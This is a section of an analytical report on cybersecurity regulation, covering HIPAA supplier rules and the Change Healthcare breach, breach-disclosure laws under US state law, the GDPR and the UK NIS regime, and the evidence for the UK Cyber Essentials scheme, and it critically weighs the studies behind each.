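The difference-in-differences estimate is a reduction of about ten breaches a month, but nearly all of it comes from the increase among providers. The small fall among suppliers could easily be due to chance. The method assumes that, without the new rules, breaches at suppliers would have risen by the same number as breaches at providers, from 3.6 a month to 12.9. If they had instead risen by the same percentage, they would have reached about 6.1 a month, and the estimated effect would shrink to about three a month. In the journal version of the study, Yaraghi and Gopal (2018) use a projection of earlier trends and estimate that the rules prevented 180 breaches.

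Ignatovski (2026), in *Business Associates' Involvement in US Health Care Data Breaches*, used a longer record and found no visible improvement. Suppliers were involved in 22.1% of reported breaches in 2009–2013, 20.9% in 2014–2019 and 36.6% in 2020–2025. This result may differ from Yaraghi and Gopal's partly because of who filed the reports. Yaraghi and Gopal appear to have counted only breaches that suppliers reported themselves. Ignatovski also included breaches where a hospital or insurer filed the report and named a supplier, which made up about half of his total. If hospitals began to file more of the reports after 2013, Yaraghi and Gopal's count could have fallen without any improvement in security.

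Ignatovski's figures do not prove that the rules failed, since supplier breaches might have risen faster without them. The later increase may also reflect how much more data hospitals had given suppliers. But there is no clear evidence that legal liability alone made suppliers safer.

### The attack on Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare, which the insurer UnitedHealth Group had owned since 2022, was one of the largest clearinghouses in the United States. It handled about 15 billion transactions a year, including bills, checks of insurance coverage and prescriptions. On 12 February 2024, criminals used stolen login details to enter a portal that staff used for remote access. Andrew Witty, then UnitedHealth's chief executive, told Congress that the portal did not have multi-factor authentication, although company policy required it on all systems reachable from the internet. The attackers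 moved through the network and copied data for nine days before they locked the company's systems with ransomware. UnitedHealth paid a ransom of $22 million.

The company eventually estimated that the breach affected 192.7 million people, more than half the US population. The breach also shut down services that hospitals relied on to get paid. When the American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals in March 2024, 94% reported financial damage and 74% reported a direct effect on patient care, such as delays in getting insurers to authorise treatment. The association represents hospitals, and hospitals in difficulty may have been more likely to reply, but even allowing for this, the disruption was unusually wide.

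HIPAA applied to Change Healthcare both directly, as a clearinghouse, and as a supplier to hospitals and insurers. The company had to analyse its risks, control access and verify the identity of users. The Security Rule did not specifically require a second login factor, so the lack of one was not automatically a violation. Regulators would have to show that the company's risk analysis or its choice of safeguards was inadequate. The Office for Civil Rights opened an investigation in March 2024.

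The company's own policy was stricter than the rule, so the immediate failure was in implementation (q in the formula). A count of systems with a second authentication factor might have looked good even though the attackers needed only one system without it.

Hospitals had little power to prevent the attack. HIPAA required them to have a contract in which the supplier promised to protect patient data, but it did not require them to check whether the supplier kept that promise. A hospital could have met all its own security duties and still been unable to send bills for weeks. This is concentration risk, where many organisations fail together because they depend on the same provider. Breach reports capture only part of that harm, because they count people whose data was exposed, not delayed treatment or unpaid bills.

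Even counts of the people affected by breaches can be incomplete. Ignatovski attributes 44.8% of all people affected since 2009 to breaches involving suppliers. But the standard deviations in his study are too small for his data to include any supplier breach affecting more than about 35 million people. The Change Healthcare breach, which affected 192.7 million, must therefore be missing or recorded at a fraction of its size. Adding those 192.7 million people would raise the supplier share to about 58%.

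### The proposed revision

In January 2025 the department published a proposal that would shift the Security Rule from flexible risk management towards prescribed controls. According to Mondaq's *Final Action On HIPAA Security Rule Modifications Now Projected For July 2027*, the proposal would expand the requirements for encryption and second login factors and abolish the "addressable" category. Organisations would have to scan for weaknesses every six months, and test their defences by simulated attack and audit their own compliance every year. They would also need written verification from each supplier, at least once a year, that it had certain technical protections.

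A clear requirement would have made it easier to penalise Change Healthcare for the unprotected portal. It might not have prevented the attack, since the company had already failed to follow a similar policy of its own. The scans and simulated attacks might have helped more, because they look for gaps in controls that an organisation believes it has. A supplier's written assurance would have helped only if someone had checked the systems it covered.

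The department expected the changes to cost about $9 billion in the first year. It calculated that the rule would pay for itself if it reduced the number of people affected by breaches by 7 to 16%, but it had no measured estimate of how many breaches the rule would prevent. TechTarget's *OCR director defends HIPAA updates* reports that more than 100 hospital systems and other health organisations asked the department in December 2025 to withdraw the proposal, objecting to its cost and timetable. Paula Stannard, who heads the Office for Civil Rights, replied in March 2026 that doing nothing also had a very high cost, but said that her office had not decided which changes, if any, to adopt.

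The department has since moved the projected date for a final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the work from "final rule stage" to "long term actions", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027* suggests that officials may be considering a narrower version. Alder's *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the department finalised a different HIPAA rule, on patients' rights to their records and the coordination of care. The security duties last revised in 2013 therefore remain in force, including the distinction between required and addressable measures.

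## Laws that require breach disclosure and incident reporting

A disclosure law lets a firm choose its own security measures but requires it to report when they fail. California introduced the first American law of this kind for personal data in 2003, and by 2018 every state had one. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required similar reports since May 2018. Separate British and European rules require operators of essential services, such as hospitals and railways, to report serious disruptions.

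Reporting duties are meant to reduce harm and to give authorities data on how much harm occurs and what causes it. Firms that fear exposure may spend more on security, and people who learn that a firm has lost their data can stop criminals from opening accounts in their name. The two purposes can conflict, since a firm with a lot to lose from exposure also has a strong reason not to report.

### Identity theft after the American state laws

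Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, estimated that disclosure laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by an average of 6.1%. They used complaints of identity theft that victims made to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 2002 to 2009, because the laws themselves raise the number of reported breaches. They compared changes in states that had adopted a law with changes in states that had not yet done so, adjusting for income, unemployment, other kinds of fraud and laws that let people freeze their credit reports. In an early version of the study, with data to 2007, they estimated a reduction of only about 2%, as Schneier reported in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*.

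Romanosky and colleagues found no sign that states with more identity theft passed their laws sooner, which makes a selection effect less likely. But the 6.1% reduction is hard to interpret because the complaints cover all identity theft, including theft from stolen wallets and post. Breaches accounted for at most about 35% of cases with a known cause. If the 6.1% is a share of all complaints, breach-related identity theft must have fallen by about 17%, a large drop for a law that mainly requires firms to send letters. However, those letters may have prompted more victims to complain, which would hide part of the benefit.

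Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, studied breaches as well as identity theft from 2005 to 2019. Their breach data came from the non-profit Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and their identity theft data from the FTC. They found that the laws had no significant effect on the number of breaches or of exposed records, even where customers could sue. They reproduced the earlier fall in identity theft with data for 2005–2010, but it was not statistically significant over the full period. The table converts their main estimates to percentages.

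| Outcome | Period | Estimated effect of a law | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of breaches | 2005–2019 | −4% | −24% to +21% |
| Records exposed | 2005–2019 | +16% | −71% to +356% |
| Identity theft complaints | 2005–2010 | −5% | −9% to −1% |
| Identity theft complaints | 2005–2019 | −3% | −8% to +2% |

Vaaler and Greenwood's intervals are too wide to support their claim of precise evidence of no effect. Their results are consistent with a law that prevented a fifth of all breaches. They also treated any difference below 36% of a standard deviation as negligible, which for exposed records would include a fivefold increase.

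### Why the two studies differ

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Vaaler and Greenwood's interval for the long-run effect on identity theft includes a fall of 6.1%, so the benefit may have faded after 2010 or persisted undetected. Fading is plausible because criminals developed larger markets for stolen identities in the 2010s. But the later years add little information about the laws, because only five states still lacked one by the end of 2009.

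The studies also date some laws differently. Romanosky and colleagues date the Florida and Texas laws to 2005 and Connecticut's to 2006. Vaaler and Greenwood use 2014 for Florida, 2009 for Texas and 2012 for Connecticut, possibly the dates of later versions. Treating a state as unregulated when it already had a law would make any real effect look smaller.

Neither study can fully test whether firms improved their security. A firm's duty to notify depends on where its customers live, so a retailer based in Alabama, which had no law until 2018, had to notify its Californian customers from 2003. If the early laws led national firms to protect all their data better, breaches would have fallen in states with and without laws, and a comparison between states would not show the improvement. Identity theft is a better outcome to compare because the victim's state determines whether the law requires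 that they be notified, but the comparison still mainly measures the effect of what people did after being warned.

### Do customers punish firms for breaches?

Fear of exposure motivates firms only if exposure harms them. In September 2014 Home Depot, an American home improvement chain, disclosed that criminals had stolen 56 million payment card numbers. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, compared 188 Home Depot stores within three miles of a Lowe's, its main competitor, with 114 that had no Lowe's that close. If angry customers had switched to Lowe's, the stores near one should have lost more sales in the weeks after the disclosure.

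They found no such difference. Their estimate for sales is too imprecise to rule out a loss of about 16%, but their estimate for customer visits makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The study covers only one retailer, and a breach has other costs, such as lawsuits and replacement cards. Investors also react, though not always for long. An earlier study that Romanosky and colleagues cite found that share prices fell by 0.6% on the day of disclosure and soon recovered.

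### Combining disclosure with security duties

Disclosure may work better when firms also have to follow security rules. *The Efficacy of Cybersecurity Regulation* (Thaw, 2014) examined 2,107 American breaches from 2000 to 2010. Of these, 810 were at healthcare and financial organisations, which already had federal security duties under HIPAA or a similar law for finance. The other 1,297 were at organisations without such duties.

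Breach reports rose as states adopted disclosure laws and began to fall in about mid-2008, by which time Thaw assumes that firms knew they had to report. They then fell about four times as fast at organisations without federal duties as at healthcare and financial firms, which had them. Thaw reasons that the healthcare and financial firms improved more slowly because they were already better protected, and he concludes that disclosure combined with federal duties may be as much as four times more effective than disclosure alone.

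The evidence for this is weak. Breach reports would also have fallen slowly at healthcare and financial firms if the federal rules had achieved little and those firms were slow to improve. Their decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), and Thaw acknowledges that the gap between the two groups varies with the starting date. He also compares numbers of breaches rather than percentages, and the organisations without federal duties had more breaches to begin with.

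Thaw's interviews with corporate security chiefs give a better reason to combine the two approaches. State disclosure laws generally exempt encrypted data, so firms had an incentive to concentrate on encryption. He found that these laws made firms rely less on their technical experts, while the federal rules made them rely more.

### Breaches after the GDPR

The GDPR requires a firm to take security measures appropriate to the risk, notify its regulator of a breach within 72 hours and warn the people affected if the risk to them is high. The effect of disclosure is difficult to isolate because these duties took effect together with the threat of large fines, as *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (2024) points out.

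*Regulating data* (Motoki and Pinto, 2025) compared American firms exposed to the GDPR with unexposed ones. The exposed firms lost 0.7 to 1.1% of their market value in the week the regulation became enforceable. They also became less likely to report a breach, mainly because they reported fewer cases of hacking and malware, according to the University of East Anglia, which publicised the study. Greater investment in security could explain the drop, but so could concealment, because the GDPR also made it more costly to admit a breach, and a firm may be able to hide a hack that nobody outside has noticed.

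Data from criminal markets avoids that problem because it does not depend on firms' reports. *The Effects of Privacy Regulation on the Supply of Stolen Data* (Frailey, 2024) uses records of stolen data traded online between 2017 and 2023. In a difference-in-differences comparison, the number of traded breaches from countries covered by the GDPR fell by about 60%, but the total number of stolen records did not change significantly. The average package of data from those countries grew by nearly 70% in the long run.

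Frailey argues that better security and smaller stores of data made minor targets less worthwhile, so hackers concentrated on larger ones. If breaches fell to 40% of their earlier number and each was 70% larger, the total number of records breached would fall by about a third. A fall of that size may have been too small to detect in such variable data. The traded data is also incomplete, because criminals keep some of what they steal. Still, this is the best evidence that breaches became rarer under the GDPR, and it suggests that the fall in the number of breaches overstates the benefit to the people whose data firms hold.

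*Cybersecurity* (2025), by the French data protection authority CNIL, estimates that the duty to disclose breaches has prevented €585 million to €1.4 billion of losses from identity theft across the EU since 2018. CNIL calculated this by applying reductions of 2.5 to 6.1% found in earlier research to the cost of identity theft. The 6.1% figure matches the American result for 2002–2009, so the estimate assumes that European law works about as well as the early American laws and adds no independent evidence that it does.

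### What Britain's incident reports cover

Britain's Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations of 2018 require operators of essential services to report any incident with "a significant impact on the continuity" of the service. Regulators for each sector set their own thresholds. In English healthcare, an incident must be reported if it puts more than 50 patients at risk of clinical harm. One threshold for digital services is 750,000 user-hours of lost service.

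The regulators send their annual reports to GCHQ, an intelligence agency exempt from freedom of information law, so Ali and Hicks (2026) requested the 2024 figures from the regulators themselves for *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations*.

| Sector | All NIS reports, 2024 | Cybersecurity reports |
|---|---|---|
| Health, Scotland | 34 | 7 |
| Northern Ireland, all sectors | 33 | 8 |
| Transport | 11 | 3 |
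| Water, England and Wales | 9 | 3 |
| Health, England | 6 | 5 |
| Digital services | 5 | 2 |
| Digital infrastructure | 4 | 2 |
| Civil aviation | 1 | 0 |
| Energy, and water in Scotland | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **103** | **30** |

The 30 cybersecurity reports cover fewer than 30 separate attacks. Several health boards reported the same breach at a supplier, which accounts for five of the seven reports from Scottish healthcare. Northern Ireland's government said none of its incidents was a direct attack on the organisation that reported it.

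The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) handled 89 incidents that it classed as "highly significant and significant" in the year to August 2024. Ali and Hicks infer that the 30 NIS reports may miss around two-thirds of such incidents. That would be true only if all 30 reports were among the 89 incidents and operators should have reported all 89, and neither is known.

The two counts cover different 12-month periods and use different definitions of a serious incident. The NCSC also helps government bodies and large companies outside the NIS Regulations, and it learns of attacks from sources other than mandatory reports. A spy who copies secret files without interrupting a service could cause a nationally significant incident that no operator has to report under the regulations. The comparison suggests that NIS reports omit some serious attacks, but it cannot show how often operators break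 the law by failing to report.

There are other reasons to suspect under-reporting. Ali and Hicks cite an estimate that only about 3% of cyber incidents become public. A fuller report by CNIL describes research suggesting that a company's best strategy may be to disclose a minor attack and conceal a large leak. If it does, its customers suffer the consequences without knowing which company was responsible. The Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016) suggests that oversight may be necessary to make firms comply. Operators that do report can be late. In 2024, the Scottish government received 11 of 20 NIS reports more than 72 hours after the incident.

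### British and American reforms

The British government reviewed the NIS Regulations in 2020 and 2022. The second review found that more than half of operators had updated or strengthened their policies and processes since 2018, but this change does not show that attacks caused less disruption.

In November 2025 the government introduced a bill to extend the regulations to data centres, firms that manage other organisations' computer systems, and critical suppliers. As introduced, it required a first notice within 24 hours and a full one within 72, with copies to GCHQ. It also broadened the definition of an incident from events that have an adverse effect to events "capable of having" one. Ali and Hicks note that the bill did not require a full investigation of the cause. This omission could limit the bill's value for prevention, since the English health department did not know how attackers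 had gained access in any of the five ransomware cases it recorded in 2024.

The United States is also moving towards wider reporting. A 2022 law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, once the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issues detailed rules. The agency proposed those rules in 2024 and reopened them for comment in February 2026. Since late 2023, companies listed on American stock exchanges have also had to tell investors about a cyber incident within four business days of deciding it is material.

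### What a rise in reports can mean

The number of reports depends on how many incidents occur and on how many of them pass through three filters:

reports = incidents × share detected × share covered by the rules × share of those that firms report

With invented figures, three very different changes can each double the number of reports:

| | Incidents | Detected | Covered | Reported | Number of reports |
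|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 50% | 20% | 60% | 60 |
| Worse security | 2,000 | 50% | 20% | 60% | 120 |
| Better detection | 1,000 | 100% | 20% | 60% | 120 |
| Wider rules | 1,000 | 50% | 40% | 60% | 120 |

Harm has probably doubled in the second row. It may have fallen in the third, because firms that detect intruders can remove them sooner, and it has not changed in the fourth. Incident totals in EU finance and reports of AI incidents are ambiguous in the same way.

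The GDPR shows how wider reporting rules can raise the number of recorded breaches. *GDPR Anti-Patterns* (2019) reports that European regulators received 41,502 breach notifications in the regulation's first eight months, whereas an earlier count had found only 945 breaches worldwide in the first half of 2018. The number rose because firms had to report many incidents that they could previously have kept private, not because security suddenly worsened. English healthcare could see a similar jump. The health department received six NIS reports for 2024 and another 48 about incidents below the reporting threshold. If a new definition covered them all, the official count would rise from six to 54 with no increase in actual incidents.

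The NCSC's figures are harder to explain:

| Year to August | Incidents handled | "Highly significant and significant" |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 371 | 62 |
| 2024 | 430 | 89 |
| 2025 | 429 | 204 |

The total barely changed in the last year, but the share the NCSC classed as significant rose from 21% to 48%. Attacks may have become more serious, or the agency may have changed which cases it took on or how it classified them. Ali and Hicks suggest the rise makes under-reporting under the NIS Regulations even worse, but they have no NIS figures for the later year.

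To distinguish between these explanations, regulators could separately count reports that would have met the old threshold and came from organisations the old rules already covered. That would remove the effect of wider rules, but not of better detection or greater willingness to report. Regulators could also compare reports with harm that others record, as the American studies did with identity theft complaints. For essential services, such harm could include cancelled operations and train delays caused by computer failures.

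## Cyber Essentials and required technical controls

Cyber Essentials, a British certification scheme launched in 2014, requires organisations to adopt five basic controls to earn a certificate, whereas breach disclosure laws leave firms to choose their own security measures. The scheme grew out of investigations by CESG, the forerunner of the NCSC, into attacks on several large organisations. According to *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, by Anne W of the NCSC, the attackers were skilled but used ordinary techniques, and CESG concluded that one or more of the five controls would have stopped them.

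### What the scheme requires

The five controls are:

- Firewalls, which block connections from the internet except to services the organisation needs.
- Secure configuration, which means setting up computers and network devices to do only what their users require.
- User access control, which gives each account access only to what its owner needs.
- Malware protection, which stops known malicious software and untrusted programs from running.
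- Security update management, which means installing vendors' fixes (patches) for known flaws.

The requirements became stricter on 27 April 2026. Organisations must install high-risk and critical updates within 14 days of release, according to ITPro's *What businesses need to know about the update to Cyber Essentials* (2026). They also fail automatically if they have not switched on a second login factor for every user of a cloud service that offers one, even if it costs extra, as Krause (2026) explains in *Cyber Essentials update could put your public sector contracts at risk*.

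Cyber Essentials has two levels of certificate, and both last a year. For the basic level, the organisation completes an online self-assessment with board sign-off, and an approved certification company reviews the answers and supporting documents. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems. In the year to June 2026, organisations received 46,245 basic certificates and 15,185 Plus certificates, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* (2026). Plus holders also appear in the basic count, so about two-thirds of certified organisations relied on self-assessment alone. Applicants pay for their certificates and can choose among more than 340 certification companies, which gives those companies some of the same incentive to be lenient that Gujarat's auditors had.

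Since October 2014, suppliers have needed a Cyber Essentials certificate for central government contracts that involve sensitive or personal information or certain technical products and services. This rule is the main source of demand. In a survey for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), 35% of users gave government contracts as their main reason for first getting certified. Some large companies also require the certificate from their suppliers. Even so, fewer than 1% of British businesses hold one.

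### Would the controls stop attacks?

Such, Ciholas and colleagues (*Basic Cyber Hygiene*, 2019) tested the controls on paper. They randomly selected 200 flaws from a public catalogue of about 10,500 covering 2013 and 2014. They interviewed four small and medium-sized firms, in finance, scientific services, web development and hospitality, and modelled their networks. Two researchers independently judged whether the five controls would protect each network. Of the 200 flaws, 137 affected at least one firm.

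| Effect of the five controls | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully mitigated | 95 | 69.3% |
| Partly mitigated | 40 | 29.2% |
| Not mitigated | 2 | 1.5% |

For 38 of the 40 partly mitigated flaws, the protection depended on a patch that the vendor had yet to release, and the firm was exposed until then. Supporters of the scheme nevertheless often add the first two rows together to get 98.5%, or about 99%. *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (Such, Vidler and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report on the same research, says that none of the attacks would have been stopped without the controls. That comparison assumes a network with no protection at all, whereas the finance firm, for example, already had a firewall.

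The UK government sponsored the research, and Such and colleagues acknowledge its limits. They assumed that firms would follow the guidelines almost perfectly and install patches promptly, which amounts to setting the quality of implementation (q in the residual risk formula) to 1. They considered only remote attacks with widely available tools, so the study did not cover phishing, dishonest employees or targeted attacks.

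Another limitation is that they counted flaws rather than attacks. Attackers exploit only about 5% of known flaws and choose the ones that suit them, as Woods and Seymour (2024) point out in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, a review of research on security controls. The controls could therefore protect against 98.5% of randomly chosen flaws but a much smaller share of real attacks.

In *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, Badva and colleagues (2024) used a security company's reports on 50 real breaches, 45 of which had enough detail to analyse. They broke each breach into steps and asked which control could have blocked each step. The five Cyber Essentials controls alone could have stopped 25 of the 45 breaches at the earliest point. Another 19 would have needed both those controls and others, such as staff training or log monitoring, and one would have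 needed only the other controls.

Firewalls and secure configuration were each relevant to 39 of the breaches, but patching was relevant to only 19 (42%). In the 2015 study of random flaws, patching was relevant in 87.5% of cases. Many real intruders do not need an unpatched flaw, because they can get in when an employee opens a malicious attachment or when a system is badly set up.

The figure of 25 out of 45, or 56%, is a more realistic guide than 98.5%, but it could be too high or too low. The researchers knew how each attack had unfolded, which makes it easier to identify a control that would have stopped it. But they saw only successful attacks, so the figure leaves out any that basic controls had already blocked. *Mind the security gap*, a dissertation on the scheme, also mentions several high-profile organisations that were breached while they held a certificate.

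### The insurance figure

The British government's main evidence for Cyber Essentials is that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim. The cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, cited this figure when she said "we can now prove" that the scheme improves security (Clark, in *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*). A 2026 government campaign also presents it as "proving it works". Insurance claims do measure outcomes, since each one normally involves a real loss. But the figure compares firms that chose to get certified with firms that did not, so selection effects may bias it.

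Suppose that 1% of uncertified firms make a claim each year, compared with 0.08% of certified firms, a rate 92% lower. Suppose also that the certified firms were more careful to begin with, and that 0.2% of them would have made a claim without the scheme. The scheme then reduced their claim rate by 60%, from 0.2% to 0.08%. Among 10,000 certified firms, it prevented 12 claims a year, reducing the total from 20 to 8. The same number of uncertified firms would make 100 claims, which is 92 more, but 80 of those 92 are due to the difference in care that existed before certification.

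The result depends heavily on a number that nobody has measured:

| Claim rate of certified firms without the scheme (invented) | Actual claim rate | Reduction due to the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.08% | 96% |
| 1% | 0.08% | 92% |
| 0.5% | 0.08% | 84% |
| 0.2% | 0.08% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 20% |

The top row shows that selection can also make a benefit look smaller than it is. Firms that handle sensitive government data may attract more attacks than others, and many of them got certified because a contract required it, not because they were unusually careful. However, DSIT itself suggests that certified organisations may be more inclined towards good security, which would make the 92% figure too high.

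The data has further problems because it comes from the provider of the free insurance that accompanies certification. According to *Cyber Liability Insurance* by IASME, which runs the scheme, this cover has a standard limit of £25,000 and is only for organisations with a turnover below £20m, so large firms are excluded. Uncertified firms with similar insurance have presumably paid for it, perhaps because they expected to need it, while a firm that received its cover free may forget that it can claim. Neither Clark nor Anne W gives the number of claims or says whether the insurer adjusted for firms' size or industry.

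The figure has also changed quickly. NCSC's *Annual Review 2022* (2022) put the reduction in claims at 60% for small and medium-sized firms, the following year's review put it at 80%, and by October 2024 it was 92%. The claim rate of certified firms thus fell from 40% to 8% of the rate for uncertified firms in about two years, although the five basic controls stayed the same. Stricter requirements may explain some of this, but so may small numbers of claims or a change in the firms compared.

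The NCSC likens the attacks that the scheme is meant to prevent to a thief trying front doors to see which are unlocked. If attackers blocked by one organisation attack another instead, the 92% figure overstates the benefit to the country. This displacement is probably limited, because automated attacks can try every organisation anyway.

A rule change on 27 April 2026 may allow a better test. Organisations now fail automatically if they lack a required second login factor, but those that renewed their certificates just before that date could avoid this rule for up to a year longer than those that renewed just after. If renewal dates are mostly a matter of chance, an insurer could compare the two groups' claims with little selection bias. However, claims are so rare that the comparison could detect only a large effect, and some firms may have renewed early to avoid the rule.

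### The government's evaluation

DSIT's evaluation relied mainly on separate surveys of 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never been certified. Among the holders, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats, and 85% said that the scheme had improved their understanding of the risks. The evaluation did not try to count successful attacks, because they may be infrequent and firms may not disclose them.

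These answers are weak evidence about residual risk. Organisations that had never been certified reported similarly high levels of understanding and confidence, which DSIT attributes to overconfidence. The survey of holders went out largely through the companies that sell the certificates, and only 6% of the uncertified organisations contacted by phone took part. When DSIT asked holders about cyber incidents since they began using the scheme to manage their suppliers, 8% had noticed a reduction and 57% said it was too difficult to judge.

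Holders also thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls without the scheme. If they are right, certification has done little to reduce their risk, however well the controls work. In a separate 2023 government survey, 20% of businesses, and 61% of large ones, reported having all five controls in place, far more than held a certificate. But some holders told DSIT in interviews that the process had exposed weaknesses they had not known about. Three-quarters of holders had also taken security measures beyond the five controls, although careful firms might have done this anyway.

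### Which controls predict fewer incidents

Woods and Seymour reviewed 18 studies, 11 by companies and seven by academics, that relate real organisations' security controls to incidents or losses. The best predictor of harm was an organisation's attack surface (the parts of its systems that an attacker could try to use). The next best was how quickly it installed patches. For example, among the insurer Coalition's policyholders, those using software that no longer received patches were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim.

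Part of a company's attack surface reflects its size. In a study of web-hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains they managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks, and adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. A company can still reduce its attack surface without giving up customers, by closing unused connections and removing unnecessary features, which security specialists call hardening.

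Marsh, an insurance broker, compared claims between organisations that answered yes and those that answered no to questions about 11 controls. The table shows six of these controls, and its last column converts Marsh's ratio to a percentage.

| Control | Claim rate without it, relative to with it | Fewer claims among organisations with it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening | 5.58 | 82% |
| Tighter control of administrator accounts | 2.92 | 66% |
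| Monitoring of computers and other devices | 2.23 | 55% |
| Security training | 1.76 | 43% |
| Email filtering | 1.56 | 36% |
| Second login factor | 1.44 | 31% |

A second login factor ranked last of the 11 controls, although a study of Microsoft accounts found that it reduced the risk of a break-in to an individual account by 99%. Woods and Seymour suggest that organisations may apply it inconsistently, as Change Healthcare did, or that Marsh's clients may face more capable attackers.

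The two results may also be more compatible than they appear. If stolen passwords led to about a third of insurance claims, a control that stopped nearly all attacks using them would reduce claims by about a third, close to Marsh's 31%. In the formula, effectiveness (e) would be close to 1 and the share of the loss that the control addresses (s) would be about a third.

Marsh's ranking is vulnerable to selection bias because Marsh tested each control separately, and organisations that have one control tend to have others. In another study in the review, 69% of ransomware victims with a second login factor paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without one. A second login factor does not restore encrypted files, so the difference probably comes from better security and planning in general. The high figure for hardening could have a similar explanation.

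### Should governments mandate specific controls?

Woods and Seymour conclude that rules mandating specific controls are "unlikely to result in risk reduction", because results depend more on how well an organisation implements a control than on whether it has one. The hospital study by Angst and colleagues supports this view, as it found no fall in breaches among hospitals with more security products. Woods and Seymour would rather have governments help organisations maintain their systems. They praise public catalogues of software flaws, especially the US list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, which helps firms decide what to fix first.

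The review concludes more than its evidence supports. The 18 studies compare organisations by the controls they have, not by whether they are under a legal duty. Poor implementation weakens a control but rarely makes it worthless, and even the lowest-ranked control in Marsh's study was associated with nearly a third fewer claims. A rule can also address the quality of implementation directly, as Cyber Essentials does with its 14-day deadline for patches and its independent tests at the Plus level. Hardening and patching, which performed best in the review, correspond closely to three of the scheme's five controls.

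Woods and Seymour also suggest that the public catalogues helped make patching so effective, but they don't test this. The US list of exploited flaws was itself tied to a mandate, which required federal civilian agencies to fix the listed flaws by set dates.

Woods and Seymour both have ties to Coalition, an insurer whose claims report is one of the 18 studies, although the article declares no conflict of interest. An insurer has good reason to find out what reduces claims, but it may also benefit if firms look to insurers rather than regulators for security advice. Woods and Seymour acknowledge the risk of bias in industry research and note that its main findings favour routine maintenance over products a company could sell.

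Another study in the review offers some support for a simple baseline. In a survey of Israeli firms, 42% of those with six easy controls reported being victims of an attack, compared with 80% of the others. The six included prompt updates, a second login factor and a strong password policy. The difference is large, but it doesn't prove that the controls prevented attacks, because the firms reported both themselves.

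A mandatory baseline also has practical advantages. Many small firms lack the expertise to assess their own risks, and 72% of the uncertified organisations in DSIT's survey used no other security scheme or standard. Firms also have too little reason to protect customers and business partners who would bear part of the cost of a breach. An inspector can more easily check whether a firm has installed a critical update within 14 days than whether its security is "reasonable and appropriate", the standard American hospitals must meet.

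Uniform rules fit some organisations badly. Krause, who assesses firms for the scheme, describes a station operations room where staff on different shifts share terminals and need information within seconds, and a charity with constantly changing volunteers in hundreds of shops. Both would now fail because the scheme requires a second login factor. They could redesign how people log in, but a rushed solution, such as a shared phone that approves every login, would satisfy the rule while providing much less protection.

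Enforcement would also be expensive. Joseph Jarnecki of the defence research institute RUSI told The Record, for *Trickle-down cyber economics*, that he did not know whether a general mandate would justify its cost. The scheme had just under 1,000 assessors in 2024, so if all 5.7 million British businesses needed a certificate every year, each assessor would have to handle about 25 every working day.

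A narrower mandate, limited to businesses with 50 or more employees, looks much more feasible. Britain has only about 53,000 of them, not many more than the number of organisations that already get certified each year. The mandate would leave out most small firms but cover many of the organisations whose failure would disrupt others. If the government introduced it in stages by size, researchers could compare firms just above and just below each threshold to measure the effect on claims.

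### When patching causes harm

Patches and other security updates can break working software. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to its intrusion-detection software without rolling it out in stages. About 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, by Microsoft's estimate, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked, so patching may explain only a few of them. This kind of harm is part of D in the formula.

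Patching immediately can be worth the risk of an outage when attackers are already using the flaw. Suppose, with invented figures, that an immediate patch has a 2% chance of causing a £10,000 outage, and a week of testing cuts that chance to 0.5%. If attackers are already using the flaw, each day of delay adds a 0.1% chance of a £200,000 breach.

| | Expected cost of patching at once | Expected cost of patching after a week |
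|---|---|---|
| Attackers are using the flaw | £200 | £1,450 |
| There is a 5% chance that attackers are using it | £200 | £120 |

Given these figures, a firm should patch an exploited flaw at once but test most other patches before installing them. A single 14-day deadline leaves time for testing, but it lets a firm remain compliant while attackers exploit a flaw for two weeks. A shorter deadline for flaws known to be under attack would reduce that risk without forcing firms to rush every update.

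## Certifying suppliers: card payments, SOC 2 and government cloud

Cyber Essentials is one of several certificates that customers demand from their suppliers. A company that outsources its payroll or data storage usually remains legally responsible for protecting the data. But it can rarely inspect the supplier's systems itself, so it relies on the supplier's promises and a third party's assessment.

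### How a legal duty reaches suppliers

The duty often starts in a law that applies to the customer. The GDPR, for example, allows firms to share personal data only with suppliers that offer sufficient guarantees of security. NIS2, a 2022 EU directive on cybersecurity in critical sectors, requires the organisations it covers to manage the risks from their suppliers. The customer's lawyers turn this duty into contract terms, such as promises to encrypt data and report breaches quickly, and its security staff send the supplier a questionnaire. A supplier with hundreds of customers would have to answer hundreds of slightly different questionnaires, so it pays an outside firm for a single certificate or audit report and sends that to everyone.

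This saves a lot of work, but customers need to know whether a supplier protects their data well enough, and a certificate shows only that an assessor judged the supplier to have met a general standard at some earlier date. Customers can file the certificate as proof of their own compliance without reading the report behind it.

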